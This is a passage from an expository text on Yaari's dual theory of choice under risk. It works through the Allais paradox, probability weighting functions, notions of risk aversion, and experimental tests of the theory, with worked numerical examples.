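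| 0.25 chance of 3,000 or 0.20 chance of 4,000 | 136.4 | 137.9 |

### The ratio of 40

Compared with A, B pays 1 million less on ticket 1 and 4 million more on each of the top ten tickets, a total gain of 40 million for a loss of 1 million. To prefer A, a person must therefore be cautious enough to give ticket 1 more than 40 times the average weight of the top ten tickets. This condition is 1 − f(0.99) > 4f(0.10) rewritten, so it holds for every f. The ratio of these weights is about 4 for p/(2 − p), 20 for p², 42 for p/(7 − 6p) and 297 for p³.

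Guriev reached the figure of 40 for the simplest risk-averse weights, which have only two levels. The person puts a weight R_B on every bad ticket, up to some cutoff in the line, and a smaller weight R_G on every good ticket above it. If ticket 1 is bad and tickets 90 to 100 are good, giving up the million costs 0.01 × R_B and the gain is worth 4 × 0.10 × R_G. The person takes A when

0.01 × R_B > 0.40 × R_G, or R_B > 40 × R_G.

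They also take D, because ticket 90 is then a good ticket, and losing a million on it lowers D's value by only 0.01 × R_G. If the cutoff falls inside ticket 1, part of that ticket is good, and the ratio has to be higher still. If the cutoff lies above ticket 90, tickets 1 and 90 have the same weight, so the person gives the same answer in both problems and no ratio can produce the Allais pair.

Guriev also shows where two-level weights might come from. Suppose a firm that doesn't care about risk must decide how much to spend before it learns what a project will pay. If the project pays too little, the firm borrows the difference, and if it pays too much, the firm saves the surplus at a lower interest rate. This firm values projects exactly as a dual-theory person with two-level weights does. R_B/R_G equals what the firm repays per dollar borrowed, divided by what it gets back per dollar saved.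 For the firm to make the Allais choices, this ratio would have to exceed 40. If it earned 5% on savings, it would have to pay more than 4,100% on loans. Guriev comments that such an agent expects a very high punishment for a lack of cash and a very small reward for an excess of it.

### The weighting function that experiments suggest

Researchers usually estimate a weighting function shaped like an inverted S, which raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. Tversky and Kahneman fitted

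f(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

to the choices of 25 graduate students. For gains, the median estimate of γ was 0.61. This makes f(0.10) about 0.186 and f(0.99) about 0.912, so if money counts linearly,

V(B) = 0.912 + 4 × 0.186 = 1.66 million.

This is far more than the sure million. D is worth 0.93 million and C 0.20 million, so a person with this function chooses B and D. The function gives ticket 1 about ten times the weight of ticket 90, which is the asymmetry that the Allais choices need. But the person chooses A only if ticket 1 has more than 40 times the average weight of the top ten tickets, and here it has less than five times. The function overweights small chances of winning, which makes the 5 million prize more attractive.

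With money valued linearly, the same function fits the common ratio problem. The 0.80 chance of 4,000 is worth 2,430, less than the sure 3,000, but the 0.20 chance of 4,000 is worth 1,043, more than the 872 for the 0.25 chance of 3,000.

We can also test Problem 1 without fitting a curve. The students' median cash value was $20 for a 10% chance of $200 and $188 for a 99% chance. If money counts linearly, f(0.10) is 0.10 and f(0.99) is 0.94, so B is worth 1.34 million. A dual-theory person with these ordinary valuations would therefore take B. The valuations are medians of answers to small hypothetical gambles, so they don't show what any one student would do with a million at stake.

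Rank-dependent utility, which has a utility function as well as f, can avoid this result. With the estimated weights, it predicts A if the utility of the extra 4 million is less than about 0.47 times the utility of the first million, which requires a strongly curved utility function. Tversky and Kahneman's own median estimate, u(x) = x^0.88, is nearly straight, and it gives B 1.49 times the value of A. The estimated weighting function is therefore hard to reconcile with the original Allais choices even without the dual theory's assumption that utility is linear in money.

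### Other common consequence problems

Preferring the sure amount takes much less caution in Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problems. People first choose between a sure 2,400 and the prospect with a 0.01 chance of nothing, then between a 0.34 chance of 2,400 and a 0.33 chance of 2,500. In the first problem, the risky option pays 100 more than the sure amount on each of the top 33 tickets and 2,400 less on ticket 1. To prefer the sure amount, a person needs to give ticket 1 only about 1.4 times the average weight of the top 33 tickets, compared with 40 times that of the top ten in Allais's version.

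Sarver (2024), in *Responses to Puzzles*, works through this version with linear money and f(p) = 1 − √(1 − p). In the first problem, the risky option is worth about 2,178, so the person takes the sure 2,400. In the second, the person takes the chance of 2,500, which is worth 454, over the chance of 2,400, which is worth 450. The choice changes because the worst ticket has a weight of 0.1 in the first problem, while the ticket given up in the second has a weight of only about 0.006. The same f does not predict the usual choice in Allais's original Problem 1, because it makes B worth 1.11 million, more than the sure 1 million.

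Making the person more cautious doesn't help with this version, because a very cautious person also takes the 0.34 chance of 2,400 in the second problem. With p³, the ticket just below the top 33 has about three times their average weight, so the person won't give up 2,400 on it to gain 100 on each of the 33. Powers between about 1.16 and 1.37 fit this version, and powers between about 2.25 and 16.9 fit Allais's, so no power function fits both. No odds function fits both either, because this version needs k between about 1.2 and 5.05 and Allais's needs k above 6.8. With k = 7, the person narrowly prefers the 0.34 chance of 2,400, valuing it at 164.5 against 164.3 for the 0.33 chance of 2,500.

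Wu and Gonzalez (1998), in *Common Consequence Conditions in Decision Making under Risk*, examined how choices change as the shared part of two options changes in small steps. In one set of problems, the riskier option has a 0.05 chance of $240 and the safer one has a 0.07 chance of $200. Most subjects took the safer option. When both options also had a further 0.30 chance of $200, most took the riskier one, and when the further chance was 0.90, most went back to the safer one. Under the dual theory, a person takes the safer option when

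f(0.07 + s) − f(0.05 + s) > f(0.05)/5,

where s is the shared chance of $200. The slice of f on the left therefore has to be large at s = 0, small at s = 0.30 and large again at s = 0.90. A convex f has slices that never shrink as s rises, and its slice at s = 0 is already at least 0.4 × f(0.05). Someone with p³ or p/(7 − 6p) therefore takes the safer option in all three problems and never switches.

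Wu and Gonzalez also prove that no f can make people more cautious every time the shared part improves, except the straight line f(p) = p, under which caution never changes. This extends a 1987 result by Ailsa Röell. Machina had proposed that people do become more cautious as the shared part improves, because someone who expects a very good outcome may not want to bear more risk if they miss it.

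Someone whose weighting function is p³ is a counterexample. They choose the riskier option when the shared 0.89 chance pays nothing and the safer one when it pays 1 million. If it pays 5 million, they choose the riskier option again. The safer option then pays 5 million with probability 0.89 and 1 million otherwise, and is worth 3.82 million. The riskier option pays 5 million with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, and is worth 4.85 million. The riskier option pays 4 million more on tickets 2 to 11, and a cautious person now puts a lot of weight on those tickets.

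### What the fit costs

Both p³ and p/(7 − 6p) fit the original Allais choices, and both give an even chance of 100 a value of 12.5. Even the power function with the smallest exponent that fits the choices gives only about 21. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment gave a median value of $36. With larger sums the valuations look even stranger, since a person with p³ would sell a 10% chance of 5 million for 5,000 and an 11% chance of a million for 1,331.

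However, the extreme caution doesn't have to affect the coin toss. Suppose f(p) = 0.7p for every p up to 0.99, and then f rises in a straight line to 1. This is a case of Guriev's two-level weights, in which only ticket 1 is bad and has about 44 times the weight of any other ticket. B is worth 0.7 × 1.39 = 0.973 million, so the person takes A, and D beats C by 0.35 million to 0.077 million. The same f fits the 3,000 and 4,000 problem and the 2,400 and 2,500 problem, and it values an even chance of 100 at 35, close to the students' median. The extreme caution appears near certainty instead, where a 99% chance of 100 is worth only 69.3, so this person would pay almost 31 to remove a 1% chance of losing the 100.

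Anyone whose f leads to A must undervalue small chances, near-certainties or both. Since f(0.99) must be less than 1 − 4f(0.10), someone who values a 10% chance of 100 at a must value a 99% chance of 100 at less than 100 − 4a. If they value the 10% chance at its mean of 10, they must value the 99% chance at less than 60. To value the 99% chance at 60 or more, they must value the 10% chance at less than 10.

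Because dual values scale with payoffs, this caution can't be limited to life-changing sums. A person who takes the sure million must also take a sure dollar over a ticket that pays 5 dollars with probability 0.10, 1 dollar with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. Allais's prudent people could say that a million is too much to risk, but that reason doesn't apply to a dollar. The dual theory thus allows the Allais choices under some weighting functions but not all, and the functions that produce them imply a caution that seems extreme at any stakes.

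## How to choose and read the weighting function

The Allais choices narrow down a person's weighting function f but don't identify it. To find f(p), we can ask the person what sure amount they judge exactly as good as a bet that pays 100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The dual value of the bet is 100 × f(p), so their answer divided by 100 is f(p).

### Asking the questions

Suppose someone answers 10, 30 and 60 for chances of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Then f(0.25) = 0.10, f(0.5) = 0.30 and f(0.75) = 0.60.

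These answers also put bounds on the value of prospects the person has not seen. The prospect X, which pays 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, is worth 50 × f(0.8) + 50 × f(0.3). Since f never decreases, f(0.8) is between 0.60 and 1 and f(0.3) is between 0.10 and 0.30, so X is worth between 35 and 65. The range is much narrower if f is convex, meaning its slope never falls as p rises. A convex curve never rises above the straight line between two of its points, and never drops below that line's continuation on either side. So f(0.8) is then between 0.66 and 0.68, f(0.3) is between 0.12 and 0.14, and X is worth between 39 and 41.

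Three questions reveal much less about rare events. Even if f is convex, f(0.99) could be anywhere from 0.888 to 0.984, so the weight on the worst ticket in a hundred could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.112. Anyone who needs f for rare losses should ask directly about chances such as 0.99.

### Checking the answers

If the dual theory is right, f must be the same at every stake. The person above should value an even chance of 10 at 3, and an even chance of 10,000 at 3,000. If they say 4.50 and 1,500 instead, f(0.5) is 0.45 at one stake and 0.15 at the other, and no weighting function fits both answers. They may have answered carelessly, which repeating the questions would show. If the pattern persists, their utility probably isn't linear in money, and a model of their choices needs a utility function as well as f.

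Changing the stake doesn't identify everyone who departs from the dual theory. Eugene, an expected-utility maximiser with u(x) = √x, passes the test at every stake because he values every single-prize bet the same as Dora, whose f(p) is p². Adding a sure amount to both payoffs distinguishes them. Both value a coin toss between 0 and 100 at 25, but when 100 is added to each payoff, Dora values the toss at 125, exactly 100 more, and Eugene values it at 145.7.

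One can also test whether money counts linearly without knowing f. *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* (Wakker, 1994) bases the measurement of utility on tradeoffs. Suppose a coin toss pays 50 on heads and 10 on tails. The experimenter asks how much heads would have to pay for the person to accept nothing on tails, then replaces the 50 with the answer and asks again. Both times the person gives up the same 10 on tails, and heads keeps the same weight because it is always the better outcome, so the two increases on heads must be worth the same to them. Dora answers 80 and then 110, which are equal steps of 30. Eugene answers about 105 and then 179, which are steps of about 55 and 75, because extra money matters less to him as the payoff grows.

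### Weak and strong risk aversion

Weak risk aversion means never preferring a prospect to its mean. A person who follows the dual theory is weakly risk-averse exactly when f(p) ≤ p for every p. If f(p) never exceeds p, the curve f(G) never rises above G, so the area under it, which is the prospect's value to the person, is at most the mean. If f(p) exceeds p for some p, the person values a bet that pays 100 with probability p at more than its mean of 100p.

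Strong risk aversion also covers choices between two risky prospects. A mean-preserving spread takes money from some tickets and gives the same total to tickets that already pay at least as much. If two equally likely tickets pay 40 and 60, moving 10 from the first to the second is a spread. A strongly risk-averse person never prefers the prospect after a spread to the one before it.

In the dual theory, strong risk aversion holds exactly when f is convex. Since φ(u) = f′(1 − u), f is convex exactly when the quantile weights φ never rise from worst to best. Moving one unit of money from position u in the line of tickets to a better position v changes the value in proportion to φ(v) − φ(u). If the weights never rise, this change is never positive, and the same holds for a large spread because it is a series of small ones. If f is not convex, some stretch of tickets has more weight than an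 equally long stretch just below it, and a small spread from the lower stretch to the upper one raises the value.

Under expected utility, both kinds of risk aversion amount to a concave utility function, so economists often treat them as one. Cohen (1995), in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models*, points out that the dual theory separates them. Consider a third imaginary person, Nina, whose f runs in straight lines through (0, 0), (0.5, 0.4), (0.6, 0.41) and (1, 1). It never exceeds p, so Nina is weakly risk-averse. But compare how she values two prospects with a mean of 1:

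- A 0.5 chance of 2 is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.80.
- A prospect that pays 2, 1 or 0 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 is worth f(0.6) + f(0.4) = 0.41 + 0.32 = 0.73.

The 0.5 chance of 2 is a spread of the other prospect, because it takes 1 from half of the tickets that pay 1 and gives it to the other half. Nina prefers it because the tickets that gain money have a total weight of 0.08 and those that lose money have 0.01.

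Cohen suggests that ordinary cautious people might also accept some spreads. One gamble almost always wins or loses 1,000, with a 0.001 chance of winning 2 million and the same chance of losing it. A second gamble replaces the wins and losses of 1,000 with zero but doubles the chances of winning and losing 2 million. The second is a spread of the first, yet Cohen thinks many weakly risk-averse people would choose it. That seems doubtful for anyone mainly concerned about losing 2 million.

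A weakly risk-averse person in the dual theory does always dislike one type of spread, which Quiggin called monotone. It adds a gamble Z to a prospect X, where Z has a mean of zero and is comonotonic with X, so that the good outcomes get better and the bad outcomes get worse. Values add up for comonotonic prospects, so V(X + Z) = V(X) + V(Z), and weak risk aversion means V(Z) is at most zero. The gamble added in Nina's spread is not comonotonic with the original prospect, because its payoffs from the worst ticket to the best are 0, −1, 1 and 0.

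### Between weak and strong

Whether a dual-theory person dislikes a spread that pushes two payoffs apart depends on what the other tickets pay, because those payoffs determine the ranks of the two tickets that change. In *Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk*, Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2004) derive the conditions on f under which a person dislikes the spread in each case.

- If all other payoffs lie between them, f(p) ≤ p is enough.
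- If some other tickets pay less than both, f(p)/p must never fall as p rises.
- If some other tickets pay more than both, (1 − f(p))/(1 − p) must never fall as p rises.
- If some pay less and others pay more, f must be convex.

Under expected utility the tickets that don't change cancel out, so all four cases lead to the same condition on u.

A person would pay up to f(p)/p times the mean for a chance p of winning a prize. If this ratio never falls as p rises, then between two single-prize bets with the same mean, they never prefer the one with the lower chance of winning. A person who faces a loss with probability 1 − p would pay up to (1 − f(p))/(1 − p) times the expected loss to insure against it fully. If this ratio never falls as p rises, they accept at least as high a markup on insurance against rarer losses. Either condition implies f(p) ≤ p.

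Nina meets only the condition for losses. She would pay 1.2 times the expected loss to remove a 0.5 chance of losing 100, and 1.475 times the expected loss if the chance were 0.4 or less. But she would pay 80% of the mean for a 0.5 chance of a prize and only 68% of the mean for a 0.6 chance. She therefore values a 0.5 chance of 120 at 48 and a 0.6 chance of 100 at 41, although both have a mean of 60.

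Côté, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Risk-insurance parity*, reach the same two conditions through insurance. Buying or refusing a policy is weak evidence of a person's attitude to risk, because it also depends on the price. They therefore compare a policy that pays according to the person's own loss with an equally expensive payment that has the same distribution but depends on something else, such as an index. Someone who always prefers cover for their own loss has what the literature calls insurance propensity. Each type of cover turns out to match a notion of risk aversion:

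| Risk aversion | Spreads the person dislikes | Condition on f | Type of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Those that start from a sure amount | f(p) ≤ p | Full |
| Right-handle | Those that take money only from the worst-paying tickets | (1 − f(p))/(1 − p) never falls | Losses above a deductible |
| Left-handle | Those that give money only to the best-paying tickets | f(p)/p never falls | Losses up to a limit |
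| Dual-handle | Both of these handle types | Neither ratio ever falls | Both deductible and limit |
| Strong | All | f is convex | A fixed share of every loss |

The names come from drawing losses on a line with the largest on the right. Right-handle risk aversion describes someone, such as Nina, who enjoys small gambles but insures their house. For strong risk aversion, it is enough that someone prefers a single contract, such as one that always pays half of the loss, as long as the preference holds for every possible loss. The equivalences between risk aversion and insurance cover don't depend on the dual theory.

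Dual-handle risk aversion is weaker than strong risk aversion. Suppose f is made of straight lines joining (0, 0), (0.4, 0.1), (0.5, 0.2), (0.6, 0.25) and (1, 1). Neither ratio ever falls, but a person with this f values the 0.5 chance of 2 at 0.40 and the less spread prospect at only 0.35. Hedging also differs between the two. If a dual-handle risk-averse person is indifferent between two prospects that never move in the same direction, they like a share of each at least as much as either one alone. With strong risk aversion, this holds for any two prospects the person values equally.

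### Dual moments

Eeckhoudt and colleagues define the mth dual moment of a prospect as the expected worst payoff from m independent draws. The first dual moment is the mean. Just as someone with a quadratic utility function cares only about the mean and variance, someone with a quadratic weighting function cares only about the first two dual moments. If f(p) = (1 − b)p + bp², with b between 0 and 1, then

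V = mean − b × maxiance

where the maxiance is the gap between the first two dual moments. The person who answered 10, 30 and 60 fits this formula exactly with b = 0.8. Their value for X is then 55 − 0.8 × 18.5 = 40.2, which is inside the earlier range of 39 to 41.

Differences in the third dual moment matter when f has a cubic term. Suppose four payoffs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 are equally likely. Moving the lower two together by 2 each and the upper two apart by 2 each gives 12, 18, 28 and 42. Doing the reverse gives 8, 22, 32 and 38. Both sets have a mean of 25 and a second dual moment of 18.75, so Dora is indifferent between them. A person with f(p) = p³ values them at 16 and 15.25, and so prefers the first, which has more spread among the better payoffs. Eeckhoudt and colleagues call this attitude dual prudence, and it corresponds to a positive third derivative of f. They show that a dually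 prudent person puts more effort into preventing a loss when they also face an unrelated risk.

### A local measure of risk aversion

Eeckhoudt and Laeven use a small spread to measure how a person feels about a risk that affects only a few tickets, which the value of f at a single chance does not show. Suppose the worst 45 of a hundred tickets pay 0, the next ten pay 500 and the best 45 pay 1,000. The spread lowers five of the middle tickets by 100 and raises the other five by 100. The measure is how much the person would give up on each of the ten tickets to avoid this. For Dora, the five tickets that lose have a combined weight of 0.0525 and the five that gain have 0.0475, so she would give up 100 × (0.0525 − 0.0475)/0.1 = 5 on each.

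In general, if the spread covers a fraction ε of the tickets on each side of position u, and moves them down and up by s, the amount is approximately

s × (ε/2) × f″(p)/f′(p), where p = 1 − u.

This is because the weights of the two halves differ by about ε²f″(p) and total about 2εf′(p). The ratio f″/f′ corresponds to the expected-utility measure −u″/u′ and measures how fast the quantile weights fall relative to their size. For f(p) = pᵐ it equals (m − 1)/p, so Dora's ratio is 1/p. To avoid a spread of 100, she would give up only about 2.6 per ticket on the ten worst tickets, but 50 per ticket on the ten best.

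Experimenters usually estimate inverted-S weighting functions. For people with these functions, the ratio is positive at the bad end of the line and negative at the good end, so they would pay to avoid a spread among the worst tickets and pay to have one among the best.

### Comparing two people

Under expected utility with smooth utility functions, three definitions of "more risk-averse" are equivalent. Person A is more risk-averse than person B if A would give up at least as much of the mean of any prospect to receive a sure amount instead, if A's −u″/u′ is at least as high as B's at every amount, or if A's utility function is a concave transformation of B's.

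In the dual theory, the comparison with sure amounts is easier to satisfy. Person 2 gives up at least as much as person 1 for every prospect exactly when f₂(p) ≤ f₁(p) for every p. Nina gives up at least as much as a risk-neutral person on every prospect, but she likes a spread to which the risk-neutral person is indifferent. For a comparison that covers spreads, the whole shape of f matters. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2015), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility*, prove that three conditions are equivalent for smooth, strictly increasing weighting functions:

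- f₂″/f₂′ is at least as large as f₁″/f₁′ at every p.
- Person 2 gives up at least as much to avoid every spread of the kind in the middle-ticket example, wherever it falls in the line and however many tickets it covers.
- f₂ is a convex transformation of f₁.

For example, p³ is p² raised to the power 1.5, a convex transformation, so a person whose weighting function is p³ is more risk-averse than Dora in this stricter sense.

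Many pairs of people cannot be ranked by risk aversion. People with the weighting functions p³ and p/(7 − 6p) put the same value on an even chance of 100, but they value a 0.8 chance at 51.2 and 36.4 respectively, and a 0.2 chance at 0.8 and 3.4. Which person is more cautious therefore depends on the odds.

Weighting functions are easier to compare than utility functions because f always runs from 0 to 1 and has no units. Doubling a utility function or adding a constant to it changes no choices, so its values can't be compared across people, and −u″/u′ depends on the currency. If one person's f(0.5) is 0.25 and another's is 0.36, the second values an even chance of a prize more highly, in any currency and at any level of wealth. This comparison assumes that utility is linear in money. If it isn't, a low cash value for a gamble might come from the utility function. Wakker therefore measures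 utility first, so that f describes only the attitude to chance.

### Small bets

Dora dislikes risk even when very little is at stake. Suppose she and Eugene each have 10,000 and must toss a coin to win or lose an amount s. The table shows what each would pay to avoid the toss.

| Stake s | Dora pays | Eugene pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 25 |

Dora's payment is s × (1 − 2f(0.5)), or half the stake, because she gives the loss a weight of 0.75 and the win a weight of 0.25 whatever the stake. Eugene's payment is approximately ½s² × (−u″/u′), so dividing the stake by ten divides his payment by about a hundred. Any smooth utility function is nearly a straight line over a short enough range, and a straight line means indifference to risk. If a person has both a utility function and a weighting function, Eeckhoudt and Laeven's formula adds the two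 effects, and the part due to f makes up most of the total at small stakes.

The difference also affects bets in the person's favour. Dora needs to win at least 3 for every 1 she might lose on a coin toss, so she refuses to risk 10 to win 25 and won't take even a hundredth of that bet. Eugene would take the full bet. Anyone with a smooth, increasing utility function accepts a small enough share of any bet with a positive mean. A utility function with a sharp bend at the person's current wealth would also make them cautious about small bets, but only at that level of wealth.

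Dora's caution about small bets largely disappears if she has other risks and considers them together with the bet. Suppose her income is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1,000, and an unrelated coin toss wins or loses 10. If she values the total, she would pay only about 0.10 to avoid the toss, instead of the 5 she would pay if her wealth were certain. With certain wealth, losing the toss is her worst outcome and winning is her best. But when her income varies this much, she is better off losing the toss with a high income than winning it with a low one. Wins and losses are therefore spread almost evenly along her line of tickets, and she gives them almost equal weight.

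## How the theory is tested against observed choices

Dora, whose weighting function is f(p) = p², demands the same odds on a coin toss whether the stake is 10 or 1,000, and however much she already owns. The dual theory predicts this constancy for every weighting function, so researchers can test the theory without knowing anyone's f.

### The dual paradoxes

Because V(aX + b) = a·V(X) + b, multiplying every payoff in a choice by the same positive number, or adding the same sum to each, never changes which option the theory ranks higher. If a person's preference switches after such a change, the switch contradicts the theory. Economists call it a dual common ratio effect if the payoffs were multiplied and a dual common consequence effect if a sum was added. They are counterparts of the effects derived from Allais, in which the probabilities change and the payoffs stay the same.

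According to *Paradoxes and mechanisms for choice under risk* (Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, 2014), Yaari said that the dual paradoxes could refute his theory, just as the original paradoxes had been used against expected utility. Cox and his co-authors knew of no earlier systematic test that paid people in a way suited to the theory, so they ran one. Their subjects chose between lotteries decided by drawing one of 20 numbered balls.

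| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option | How it was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 chance of $3 | 0.20 chance of $5 | Pair 3 with all payoffs halved |
| 2 | $6 for sure | 0.80 chance of $10 | Starting pair |
| 3 | 0.25 chance of $6 | 0.20 chance of $10 | Pair 2 with the chances of winning divided by four |
| 4 | 0.25 chance of $6, otherwise $12 | 0.20 chance of $10, 0.05 chance of nothing, otherwise $12 | Pair 3 with a shared 0.75 chance of nothing changed to $12 |
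| 5 | $18 for sure | 0.80 chance of $22, otherwise $12 | Pair 2 with $12 added to all payoffs |

An expected-utility maximiser makes the same kind of choice in pairs 2, 3 and 4. Someone who follows the dual theory makes the same choice in pairs 1 and 3, and the same choice in pairs 2 and 5. In pair 2 they take the sure $6 if 10 × f(0.8) is less than 6. In pair 5 they take the sure $18 if 12 + 10 × f(0.8) is less than 18, which is the same condition.

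### Why the method of payment matters

Experimenters who ask many questions usually pay for only one, picked at random, which saves money. This doesn't affect people's answers if they satisfy mixture independence, because the other questions are then a shared part of every option and cancel out. People who follow the dual theory don't satisfy mixture independence, so the method can change their answers.

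Suppose Dora chooses between a sure 24 and a coin toss for 100. She values the toss at 25, so she takes it. Now suppose she also answers a second question, in which she chooses a sure 24, and a coin decides which of her two answers counts. If she picks the toss in the first question, she faces 0, 24 or 100 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which is worth 18.25 to her. If she picks the sure amount, she gets 24 whatever happens, so she picks the sure amount. An experimenter who treats this answer as her choice between the two options alone concludes that she values the toss at less than 24.

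The distortion can also go the other way. Cox and colleagues describe a slightly risk-seeking person with f(p) = p^0.9. This person values an even chance of $55 at $29.47, so they prefer a sure $30. But if they face this choice twice and one answer is picked at random to count, they do best to take the $30 once and gamble once, which is worth $30.34 to them.

Four methods avoid the problem under the dual theory.

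- Each person makes a single choice, so there is nothing else for it to interact with.
- The experimenter pays for each choice before offering the next. Earlier winnings are then sure money, and sure money never changes a dual-theory person's ranking.
- One ball settles all the choices at the end, with the lotteries laid out so that a higher-numbered ball never pays less than a lower one. The chosen lotteries are then comonotonic, and their values add up.
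- The same single draw settles everything, but each payoff is divided by the number of choices.

The methods that use a single draw work only if the person's wealth outside the laboratory is certain, because income that varies independently of the draw changes the ranks of the payoffs.

If an experiment pays out every choice with its own draw, only risk-neutral people are sure to answer truthfully, because independent gambles partly offset one another.

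### What people chose

The experiment used all four of these methods and four others. The table shows the percentage of people who chose the safer option in the pairs that test the dual theory. Each of the 231 people in the first row faced only one pair, while everyone in the other rows faced all five.

| Payment method | People | Pair 1 | Pair 3 | Pair 2 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice per person | 231 | 39.5 | 27.6 | 15.5 | 38.5 |
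| Each choice paid before the next | 39 | 25.6 | 33.3 | 23.1 | 17.9 |
| All choices, one draw | 38 | 36.8 | 23.7 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| All choices, one draw, divided by five | 40 | 37.5 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| All choices, separate draws | 38 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| One at random, pairs not shown beforehand | 40 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| One at random, pairs shown beforehand | 40 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
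| One at random, each outcome drawn before the next choice | 40 | 22.5 | 20.0 | 42.5 | 30.0 |

Two of the four valid methods produced evidence against the dual theory. When each person made only one choice, adding $12 to every payoff raised the share of people who chose the sure amount from 15.5% to 38.5% (p = 0.031). When one random draw determined the payoffs of all the choices and each was paid in full, doubling the payoffs lowered the share of safer choices by about 14 percentage points (p = 0.046).

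These results are evidence against the theory, but not strong evidence. The percentages in the first row correspond to 9 people out of 58 and 15 out of 39. The four valid methods gave eight tests. If the theory were true and the tests were independent, at least two would still give p < 0.05 about 6% of the time. The violations also have no common pattern, since people became more cautious when the payoffs rose by a fixed sum and less cautious when the payoffs doubled.

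Expected utility did about as well as the dual theory. In the group that made one choice each, neither Allais effect was significant. The common ratio effect had p = 0.127 and ran opposite to the usual direction, with fewer people choosing the sure $6 than the 0.25 chance of $6. Two of the four methods that are valid for expected utility (one choice per person and the three that pay one at random) also produced data against it, one of them only marginally (p = 0.058).

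The payment method had larger effects than either set of paradoxes. Over all pairs, the share of safer choices ranged from 22.1% when each choice was paid before the next to 44.5% when only one randomly selected choice was paid and people had not seen the pairs beforehand. People in this last group were already much more cautious in their first choice than people who made only one choice, although the only difference was that they knew more questions would follow. Among people paid after each choice, the amount won so far had no detectable effect on the next choice (p = 0.767), which favours the dual theory.

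### Contests between theories

Two large comparisons in the same issue of *Econometrica* set the dual theory's reputation among experimenters. In Camerer and Harless (1994), *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, the evidence was 23 data sets with several thousand choices. The method assumes that people make mistakes at a constant rate, and it weighs how well each theory fits against how many patterns of choice it allows. Four theories gave the most fit for the least loss of simplicity:

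- mixed fanning, in which people become more cautious as poor prospects improve and less cautious as good ones do
- prospect theory
- expected utility
- expected value

The theories compared include expected value, which is the dual theory's special case f(p) = p, but not the dual theory itself. Expected utility fitted well when both gambles in a pair had the same possible payoffs and poorly when they didn't.

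Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked 100 pairwise questions on two occasions. They estimated each theory's functions from the answers and compared the theories using likelihood-ratio tests and the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Guriev summarises both papers as showing that the dual theory did badly, both in absolute terms and relative to expected utility and its other rivals.

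Hey and Orme paid each participant for one randomly chosen question. If the dual theory is true, people paid this way might not have revealed their real preferences. Cox and colleagues point out that such data are still usable if the whole set of answers is treated as a single choice among compound lotteries. The payment problem does not vindicate the dual theory, but it makes Hey and Orme's comparison less decisive than it looks.

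Guriev replies instead that the subjects were individuals, who should be expected to value extra money less as they get richer. A firm or a bank should care only about the total, so its preference for one project's cash flows should not depend on those of its other projects. Yet studies find that firms and banks are averse to risk. The dual theory allows both that independence and risk aversion, while expected utility does not. This is a reasonable argument about where the theory applies, but it doesn't explain the laboratory failures. Any smooth utility function of wealth is almost a straight line over a few dollars, so the diminishing value of money can hardly explain why people switched when $12 was added.

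*Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* (Harrison and Swarthout, 2016) estimates the dual theory and other models from choices that undergraduates and MBA students made for real money. Most subjects combined a loss with the money they had received to cover it and judged the net payment. This supports one feature of the dual theory, that zero has no special role, but many other theories share this feature.

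### How robust the Allais effects are

Allais's problems were part of the case for replacing expected utility, so a weakness in that evidence matters for the dual theory. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 83 experiments on the common consequence problems, with 9,152 observations, and concluded that the effect is fragile. With hypothetical prizes, people chose the Allais pair (A with D) about three times as often as the reverse pair (B with C), but with real prizes they chose the reverse pair slightly more often.

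How often people make the Allais pair of choices depends on how the gambles are presented as well as on the money involved. In an experiment by John Conlisk, 43.6% of 236 people made the Allais pair and 6.8% the reverse when the gambles were shown as the usual lists of probabilities. When the same odds and prizes were shown as a gamble in three steps, the figures were 10.8% and 17.0%. In a laboratory study with small real payoffs, only 6 of 74 students violated expected utility in either direction. In a regression by Blavatskyy and colleagues, showing plain probabilities raises the chance of the Allais pair by about 13 percentage points. Hypothetical pay raises it by about 10, but that estimate is imprecise after allowing for similarities among experiments by the same team. The Allais pair is also more common when the prizes are larger and when the middle prize is close to the top one.

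How the probability is split between the top prize and nothing affects which pair of choices is more common. Allais's risky option moves ten times as much probability to the top prize as to nothing. Experiments that split the probability evenly often find the reverse of Allais's pair. In one such experiment with 70 people, 44.3% chose B with C and 4.3% chose A with D.

Under the dual theory these reversals are harder to accommodate than the original ones. Suppose the middle prize is x, the top prize is y, and the risky option moves 0.25 of probability to each extreme. Choosing B with C then requires

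1 − f(0.75) < (y/x − 1) × f(0.25) < f(0.5) − f(0.25).

So f must rise less between 0.75 and 1 than between 0.25 and 0.5. A convex f never does this, and the inverted-S function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted doesn't either, since it rises by 0.43 between 0.75 and 1 and by 0.13 between 0.25 and 0.5.

Observed choices also conflict with law invariance. Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Risk and Rationality*, offered each subject the same Allais-type choices twice, once with a separate random draw for each option and once with a single draw for both. Each option's payoff probabilities were the same both times, so a person who follows the dual theory should choose the same way. The Allais pattern was more than twice as common with separate draws. It still appeared with a single draw, so probability weighting seems to explain part of the effect, but not most of it.

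### Noise in the common ratio test

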